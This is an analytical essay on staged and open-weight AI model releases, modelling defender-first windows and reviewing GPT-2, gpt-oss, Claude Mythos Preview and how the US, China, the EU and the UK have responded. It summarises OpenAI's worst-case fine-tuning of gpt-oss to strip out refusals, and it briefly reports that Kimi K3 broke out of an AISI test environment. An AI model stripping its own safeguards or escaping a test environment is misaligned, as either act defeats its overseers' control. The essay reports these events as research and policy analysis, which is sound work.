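Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model or approves its users. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets the weights at a later date, τ. The other two policies release the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that in the baseline the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%.

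A defender-first window works only if defenders find flaws, write fixes and install them before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Defenders finish this work at a rate of μ.

At any moment t, the chance that defenders finish in the next instant dt is μ × exp(−μt) × dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute is exp(−λS × t). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start of the window to τ gives

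μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no public release. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before τ.

| Rates per year | Average wait: defenders, adversaries | 3-month window | 1-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, λS = 4 | 24 months, 3 months | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
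| μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95 | 5 months, 13 months | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| μ = 2.5, λS = 3 | 5 months, 4 months | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the first row, defenders almost always finish too late, even with a one-year window. A longer window would not help, because adversaries would probably have a substitute well before the year was over. In the last row, postponing the public release forever still leaves defenders with only about a 0.45 chance of finishing in time, while doubling their speed to μ = 5 raises it to 0.62.

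If defenders have many flaws to fix and each takes the same time on average, the formula also gives the share they can expect to fix in time. With a result of 0.70, they would expect to leave 30% of the flaws open, and an attacker may need only one of them.

Commey's λS covers leaks in general, but not the extra risk that one of the selected defenders leaks the weights. Leaks can happen quickly. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights afterward, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Adding the extra risk to λS, at a rate of one leak per year, would lower the 0.70 in the second row to 0.56.

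λS describes how long a particular group waits for something good enough for a particular job, so a measured lag between public releases should not be used in its place. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. The λS of 3 in the last row implies an average wait of four months, but the overlap is a coincidence. The group could wait less than the measured lag if it used theft or paid access to a rival's closed model, and longer if it lacked the hardware or if the open model failed at the long attacks the group has in mind. Nobody has measured λS, λD or μ for any AI model.

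### Commey's simulation

Commey had no measured rates, so used a simulation to find the best policy under each of 2,048 combinations of 13 assumed inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from irreversibility. For each combination, Commey subtracted each policy's harms from its benefits and chose the best window length, up to two years.

| Policy | Value at the baseline | Share of combinations where it was best |
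|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the range that Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Some policies also won narrowly. The defender-first window's margin was below 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins, compared with a median winning margin of 0.227 across all policies.

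The speed of substitution had less effect on the results than opportunistic misuse or the assumed benefits of wider access. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter of the range for λS/λD and in 12.9% in the fastest. That share changed much more with opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter to 38.2% in the highest. Someone using this model to argue for or against a release therefore needs good estimates of misuse and benefits at least as much as estimates of delay.

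Commey's paper is a single preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Commey acknowledges using AI tools to develop the manuscript and code. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand. The simulation is harder to rely on, because its inputs are illustrative and it always assumes that open weights bring more general benefits than a defender-first window.

The model also excludes shocks that affect attackers and defenders at once, such as a foreign release that gives both groups a substitute on the same day. Such shocks would not necessarily change the first two formulas, which treat each group separately, but they could change the simulation's results, because harm there depends on how often one group has the capability while the other lacks it.

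Commey's model also assumes that one actor's acquisition never makes another's easier, which is a more important omission for chain proliferation. Suppose adversaries must wait an average of two months for another developer to release a similar model, and then need an average of two more months to get it working. Their average wait is four months, as in the last row of the window table, but they are less likely to succeed very early because they have two steps to complete. The defenders' chance of finishing first therefore rises from 0.45 to 0.50. A chain could also hurt the defenders. If announcing the withheld model encourages rivals to build their own, the announcement itself raises λS, and the model does not allow for that.

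### GPT-2: nine months in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest came out in November, 264 days after the announcement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

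OpenAI used the time mainly for research. It gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions, watched online forums for signs of misuse and built a program to detect GPT-2's writing. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the largest would add little risk from more credible text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their causes.

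This work produced more knowledge than protection. The detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the largest version, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Other developers built their own versions of GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI to release it in full. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large as OpenAI's biggest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that a student in Munich decided not to publish his replication, while students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. Anyone could therefore use the Brown model as a substitute for at least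 the last two months of OpenAI's staged release. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. It isn't clear whether the delay prevented any misuse. The model may have been too unreliable to help spammers much, and OpenAI admitted that it could not see what skilled groups or governments were doing. It expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills, who are also the least likely to build a substitute. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how far their replications had progressed. It therefore had no good estimate of how much delay withholding the model would cause.

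### gpt-oss: a delay for testing

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, to run more safety tests (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). OpenAI wanted to learn how dangerous the model could become once it was released and users could change it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger of two versions of an open-weight model as dangerous as possible. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained the model to solve biology problems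 using a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking competitions.

The altered model was generally less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found it about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold.

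OpenAI also checked whether other open-weight models could substitute for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model in August. They did not give the competing models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what the substitutes could do and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add.

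These tests are better evidence about substitutes than anything OpenAI had for GPT-2, but they measure performance on test questions, not how much gpt-oss would help a real attacker, who would also need materials and laboratory skills. There is also no evidence that defenders used the extra weeks to prepare. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

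Özcan and colleagues also object that when a model is compared with existing ones, the standard keeps changing. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could compare its own model with that one too. A release can therefore make the next one easier to justify even if it provides no technical help.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a window for selected defenders

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest of the three cases to Commey's defender-first window, although Anthropic never promised to publish the weights. On 7 April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. In a launch statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

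The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says they had identified more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results for the most serious flaws:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
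| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches, although many of the reports were recent. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

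On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the project's partners, about 200 in all, were a tiny fraction of those who would need them. The partners protected a much larger fraction of people, since many of them maintain software that others depend on.

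The same announcement said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes an Anthropic manager who attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan adds that the company had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, so it may also have had commercial reasons. The public had waited 63 days for a model of this class, but selected defenders kept an advantage. Fable 5 blocked high-risk cyber requests, most of which went to a weaker model, while vetted partners got Mythos 5.

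#### What defenders did with the time

Later figures give very different impressions of how much the partners fixed. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning had found about 5,500 more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* ("Anthropic expands access to its most powerful models") adds that the figures came from only 33 organisations and included over 9,300 patches, or about 7 for every 100 vulnerabilities.

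In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public dashboard, 217 of them marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's free scanning service.

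These counts cover different software. The dashboard tracks open-source projects, where outside volunteers often have to write the patch, while Glasswing partners can fix their own code. The dashboard also probably misses some fixes, because Anthropic admitted in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Even so, in both sources defenders appear to have found flaws far faster than they fixed them. In Commey's terms, μ should describe finished fixes, and a count of discoveries is a poor measure of it.

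Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found evidence of attacks on only two of them. Patches may have come in time, attackers may have preferred other flaws, or the attacks may have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether an earlier public release would have brought in enough extra defenders to outweigh the extra attackers. Commey points out that a laboratory earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so Anthropic's own judgment should not settle the matter. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested letting a neutral board choose who gets early access.

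#### How soon substitutes arrived

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 5 points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on the attack, but defenders could no longer count on having several more months.

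An attacker also does not need an equally good model to find one particular flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic increasingly saw others rediscover the same flaws as models improved. Anthropic will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after telling the maintainers, instead of 90, for reports sent from January 2027. It will allow more time for some software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

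Commey's formula applies to a single flaw if τ is the date Anthropic publishes it. Suppose attackers rediscover the flaw at a rate of 3 per year, and maintainers take three months on average to patch it (μ = 4). The chance of a patch before either rediscovery or publication is 0.47 with a 90-day deadline and 0.25 with a 30-day one. The shorter deadline can still help if it makes maintainers work faster, but they would have to cut their average time to about 40 days to bring the chance back to 0.47.

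## How governments have responded to open-weight releases

OpenAI and Anthropic decided how long to hold back GPT-2, gpt-oss and Claude Mythos Preview, but a government can make that decision for every developer in its territory. By December 2026, the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom had all considered how to respond to open-weight models, and none had imposed a general ban on publishing weights. Officials in all four expected models to spread, by which they usually meant that criminals would obtain them or a rival country would benefit from them, and hardly ever that one developer's release would cause another's.

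### The United States before Kimi K3

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study whether open weights needed special rules. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It advised the government not to restrict publication for now, but to collect evidence, decide what signs of danger would justify a change of policy, and keep the ability to act if those signs appeared.

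NTIA asked how much an open-weight model adds to the risk already posed by closed models and older tools such as search engines. That is close to asking how much the release itself changes misuse, but it leaves out other developers who might release models in response. Someone who expected a long chain of releases could have objected that a fairly harmless release may still lead to a harmful one. NTIA was also cautious about restrictions because it thought the evidence was too weak to justify them, and because companies and groups that favoured openness, including Meta and Mozilla, had urged it not to recommend any.

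#### The AI Diffusion Rule

Six months later, in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly covered chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. It exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

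The rationale for this last exemption is that keeping a closed model from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. The exemption also meant that BIS's controls would shrink as open models improved. If ten closed models needed licences and somebody released an open model better than nine of them, only the tenth would still need a licence.

The controls on weights never had any effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Trump administration's complaints had little to do with open weights. It said that the rule burdened American companies and offended the many countries ranked below the closest allies.

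#### DeepSeek-R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the most common official response was to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices. Texas did so within two weeks, and several other states followed. Two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced a bill to do the same for federal agencies because they worried that DeepSeek could pass users' data to the Chinese government. That risk is a good reason to avoid the company's own service, but an agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own servers would not send DeepSeek any data.

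Senator Josh Hawley proposed a far harsher law that would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. He made the strategic argument that American money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. The bill did not advance.

DeepSeek's R1 should have been the release most likely to make officials talk about one release setting off others, because it gave other developers both weights and a training method to build on. But banning DeepSeek's app from government phones does not stop another laboratory from using the published method.

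#### Promoting American open models

Some officials wanted to go further than device bans. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relayed a report by Axios. Officials also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach, according to The Week's *AI*. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the Commerce Department's drafts.

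In July of the same year the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which supported open models. The plan argued that these models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. The White House wanted the leading open models to be American. It proposed to make it easier for startups and researchers to get computing power and to help smaller businesses adopt open models, while leaving each developer free to decide whether to publish its weights.

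In this case, the expectation that open models would spread led Washington to promote American ones. Suppose 1,000 companies will build on open models whatever Washington does, and 700 of them will choose Chinese ones. Restricting American open models would push more of the companies to Chinese models without reducing the total, while releasing a good American model would draw some of the 700 away. This argument works only if the main concern is whose models companies use. If the concern is that some of the companies will misuse a model, a second good one doesn't help and may make things worse.

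Chinese models have since become much more popular. The Manhattan Institute reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled over 45% of the weekly total. These figures measure how much customers use Chinese models, so they support the White House's prediction about global standards, but they are not evidence that one developer's release leads to another's.

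### The American response to Kimi K3

The US government's most direct restriction on AI models in 2026 came shortly before Kimi K3's release and applied to closed models. In June, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and it later lifted the restriction, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Officials could impose and lift the restriction by dealing with a single American company, but they had no similar way to stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

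Within about a week of K3's launch, BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used restricted Nvidia chips, and officials were reportedly considering a ban or curbs on foreign open models. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes opposition to such restrictions. A group of 179 startups warned that a ban would entrench the largest American companies and act as a "tax on intelligence". David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House and still had influence with the president, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

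Opponents of a ban also expected Chinese models to spread. The Week quotes the startups' argument that restricting access to open-weight models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American companies that use them. Both sides had money at stake. The startups wanted cheap models, while critics of a ban pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public and would benefit from fewer cheap rivals.

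The White House was willing to exclude other Chinese technology. The Week reports that it banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots at around the same time. Customs officers can stop robots at a port, and few American startups depended on them.

#### One link, described as theft

American officials came closest to describing a chain of releases when they explained where K3 had come from. Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, which would be one link in such a chain. In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese companies more generally of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American developers. China's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) summarises the advisory and rejects it.

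In these accusations, officials described the harm as theft by Chinese companies from American developers, and their remedy was to make further theft harder. None of the statements predicted that K3 would in turn help a third developer build something comparable, though anyone who believed that one release leads to others would naturally have expected this. An open-weight model is easier to distil than a closed one, because its developer can't cut off access by banning accounts.

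#### The chip rule of November 2026

The largest binding measure after K3 was a rule BIS issued in November on companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop these companies from getting round existing restrictions on American chips. Its announcement does not mention open weights.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for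 American companies. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold while renting more than ten times the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for running K3. The rule will mostly affect developers that want to train large models or serve very many customers. It should slow them whether they learn from one another's releases or advance in parallel, so the rule is not evidence of which one officials expected.

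K3 is one plausible cause of the rule, because Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Vanguard USA reports that Huang had resigned days earlier over a case involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of Nvidia's customers. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

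Agencies also seem to have disagreed about the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the announcement as a sign of disagreement and notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

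The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused controls on closed weights. After the releases of R1 and K3 and almost two years of argument, the United States had fewer rules about exporting model weights than in January 2025, and more about chips. The voluntary review of advanced models that the White House was planning in August would have done little to change this.

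### China's support for open source and its draft export limits

The Chinese government encouraged open release before it proposed any limits. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, included support for open-source communities in its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights won Chinese developers trust and users around the world, although it cost them revenue.

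On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Of these, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The changes were still a draft in mid-November, but since 16 October companies have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions.

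#### What the draft covers

The banned AI technologies include tools that write and modify malicious code. Software that helps people find vulnerabilities, which defenders need too, would require a licence. So would the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

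The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the last two tests as applying only to models also trained on "important data". ChinaTalk and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the draft as covering any model that meets at least one of the three tests, which would include far more models. The law firm lists the use of important data as a separate ground for control. ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model that had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but four, including K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters.

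How a company offers a model abroad matters as much as the model's size. The ministry explained this in a Q&A that the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in full.

| How a Chinese company shares a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access, such as an app or a paid service | Outside the controls |
| A small version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
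| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

Under an automatic licence, the ministry approves an application more or less as soon as it arrives. Open releases continued. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed open-source release and overseas licensing").

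#### Chain, misuse or strategic advantage

The ministry said it wanted to prevent "improper diffusion" (不当扩散) and loss of control. It warned that tools for writing malicious code could threaten Chinese and global security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired them (English version from Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The ministry was worried about what recipients would do with these tools and did not argue that one recipient would help the next.

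Preventing misuse is a convincing reason to ban the export of malicious-code tools, but it explains the rest of the draft less well. The Indian Express opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the restricted list also includes chip design and clusters of 10,000 accelerators, which are of little use to a hacker. It argues that Beijing mainly wants to be able to slow or stop the flow of its technology whenever it chooses.

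The top-ten test supports that view. A model that ranks ninth in the world today would fall outside the test once two better ones appeared, although it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This makes most sense for a government that wants to protect a lead, although a government worried about misuse could defend it by arguing that criminals would by then have substitutes, which was the logic of the American Diffusion Rule.

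China has used the catalogue this way before. It added speech recognition, text recognition and personalised recommendations in August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. A trade expert quoted by the state news agency Xinhua advised ByteDance to consider halting the sale talks, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). ChinaTalk links the 2026 draft to another recent dispute, over Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed the deal. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the startup had moved its headquarters abroad.

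Besides weights, the draft would control source code, intermediate versions of a model, architecture designs and methods for more efficient training. These are what another developer would most want when building the next model, so this is the official text that comes closest to restricting the means by which one release leads to another. The ministry did not describe them that way, though, and a developer that publishes all of them would get an automatic licence. The draft is stricter about installing a model on one foreign customer's servers than about open publication. Beijing would surely have done the reverse if it had mainly feared that one release would set off others.

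The draft could even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for technology already in the public domain gives companies a reason to publish very large models before the rules are final. That reason is stronger if they doubt that the ministry will keep approving open releases automatically.

#### Changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Ding and Anderson report that three large developers became more cautious in the weeks after the draft. Tencent and Moonshot limited their new models' hacking abilities, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, says Beijing increasingly regards cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

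The timing is consistent with the draft being the cause but does not prove it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared. That is long enough to train a finished model to refuse hacking requests, but almost certainly too short to remove hacking material from the original training data and retrain the model from scratch. But the ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the draft's contents in advance.

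These companies also had other reasons. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work. Moonshot had been embarrassed when K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba can charge for access to a model if nobody can download it.

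### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, although they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

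ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the threshold in China's draft.

According to the preamble to the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends partly on how the developer releases the model and whether users can remove its safeguards. These factors concern direct access to the model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a later developer who modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Hardly any modified copies come near that, so the duties would fall only on successors that were themselves large projects.

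Negotiators agreed on the main provisions in December 2023, before R1 or K3 existed. Industrial policy influenced the provisions. France, Germany and Italy had argued for lighter rules a few weeks earlier, and Mistral AI, a French company that publishes open-weight models, had lobbied against strict ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the spread of open-source and commercially available models to make attacks easier for a widening range of attackers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the defence research institute RUSI, quotes this judgement but adds that most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models. It recommends that the government clarify how existing powers of investigation apply to open models. Britain has responded to open-weight releases mainly by testing the models through AISI. This may be because of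 forecasts about how far models will spread, but it may equally be because Britain has few developers capable of releasing a frontier model and wants to attract more.

### Comparing the responses

| Decision | What officials expected | Response | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, NTIA report, July 2024 | Possible misuse of open models, with little evidence yet | Monitoring | Weak evidence; lobbying for openness |
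| US, AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Open models would become substitutes for weaker closed ones | Licences for the weights of leading closed models only; never enforced | Competition with China |
| US, reactions to DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | User data would reach the Chinese government | App bans on government devices; wider bills failed | Shock at a cheap Chinese rival |
| US, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Open models could become global standards | Promotion of American open models | Industrial competition |
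| US, reactions to Kimi K3, July–September 2026 | More distillation by Chinese companies | Investigation, threats of sanctions, advice to developers | Lobbying on both sides; cheap competition |
| US, chip rule, November 2026 | Chinese companies would rent chips that they cannot buy | Licences covering data centres worldwide | Nvidia scandal; pressure from Congress |
| China, draft catalogue, October 2026 | Misuse by non-state actors; "improper diffusion" | Registration now; bans and licences proposed; automatic licences for open release | Protecting a lead; leverage over the US; the Manus sale |
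| EU, AI Act, 2024 | Risk grows with capability and reach | Lighter duties for open models below 10²⁵ operations | Growth; lobbying by European developers |
| UK, to 2026 | More attackers would have useful tools | Testing and advice | Few frontier developers to regulate |

Only in the reactions to K3 did anyone publicly claim that one developer's model had caused another's, and that claim was about a model that had already been released. The chip rule is the broadest American measure in the table, and officials justified it as closing a loophole. China's draft has the strictest rules for models themselves, but they would apply only to a few cyber tools and models trained on the most sensitive data.

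### Does the response grow with expected spread?

Historians of nuclear policy can read what officials such as Robert McNamara told one another in private as they changed their minds. No comparable records about AI are public. American agencies generally declassify records after 25 years, so their papers on K3 may not appear until about 2051. Until then, researchers have only public statements, in which officials give the reasons most likely to persuade voters, courts and other governments. An official who privately feared that one release would set off others would still have been wise to talk about theft, because theft is a much better legal basis for sanctions.

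American officials had more reason to expect further open releases in late 2026 than in July 2024, because there were more capable open models, more developers publishing them and far more people using them. Over that period, the government went from monitoring open weights to promoting them, and then repealed its only export control on weights. If expecting spread led to stricter control, the rules on weights should have become stricter instead. The government did tighten chip controls and its official position on distillation.

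Governments reacted differently to the release of Moonshot's K3, even though its weights were equally easy to download in Washington, London and Brussels. The American government investigated how Moonshot had made the model, while AISI tested what it could do. In China, where Moonshot is based, ministries later proposed licences for models of its size. The governments' different relationships with Moonshot explain these responses more simply than different expectations of how far K3 would spread. It is hard to believe that their expectations differed so much.

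Neither comparison is conclusive. Each government might have done less if it had expected no further releases, and some officials may hold very different private forecasts. But even a leaked forecast would not settle the question, since the CIA's 1957 warning about West Germany did not make Eisenhower's policy stricter. The records from 1964–1965 are more persuasive because they show officials using the domino argument to oppose exceptions. The known dispute inside the Trump administration was between people worried about national security and people worried about innovation. Going by what is public, the belief that one release will set off others has had little influence on how strictly governments treat open weights. It may have influenced chip controls more, but the Nvidia scandal and the distillation dispute make that very hard to tell.

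### Experiments on belief and response

An experiment could separate the effect of the belief from the effects of other events at the time. Researchers would describe an AI release to many people, randomly vary how far they expect it to spread, and ask what the government should do. No published survey experiment, war game or expert elicitation seems to have done this for AI.

The closest research has not tested how people respond to a forecast of more AI developers. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave randomly chosen groups different messages about an AI arms race with China. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. The messages covered national pride, the dangers of a race and common humanity, but not the prospect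 of more developers. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI that has been run dozens of times, players act as governments and companies. Its organisers have described common patterns of play, but they did not randomly assign players to different expectations about the spread of AI.

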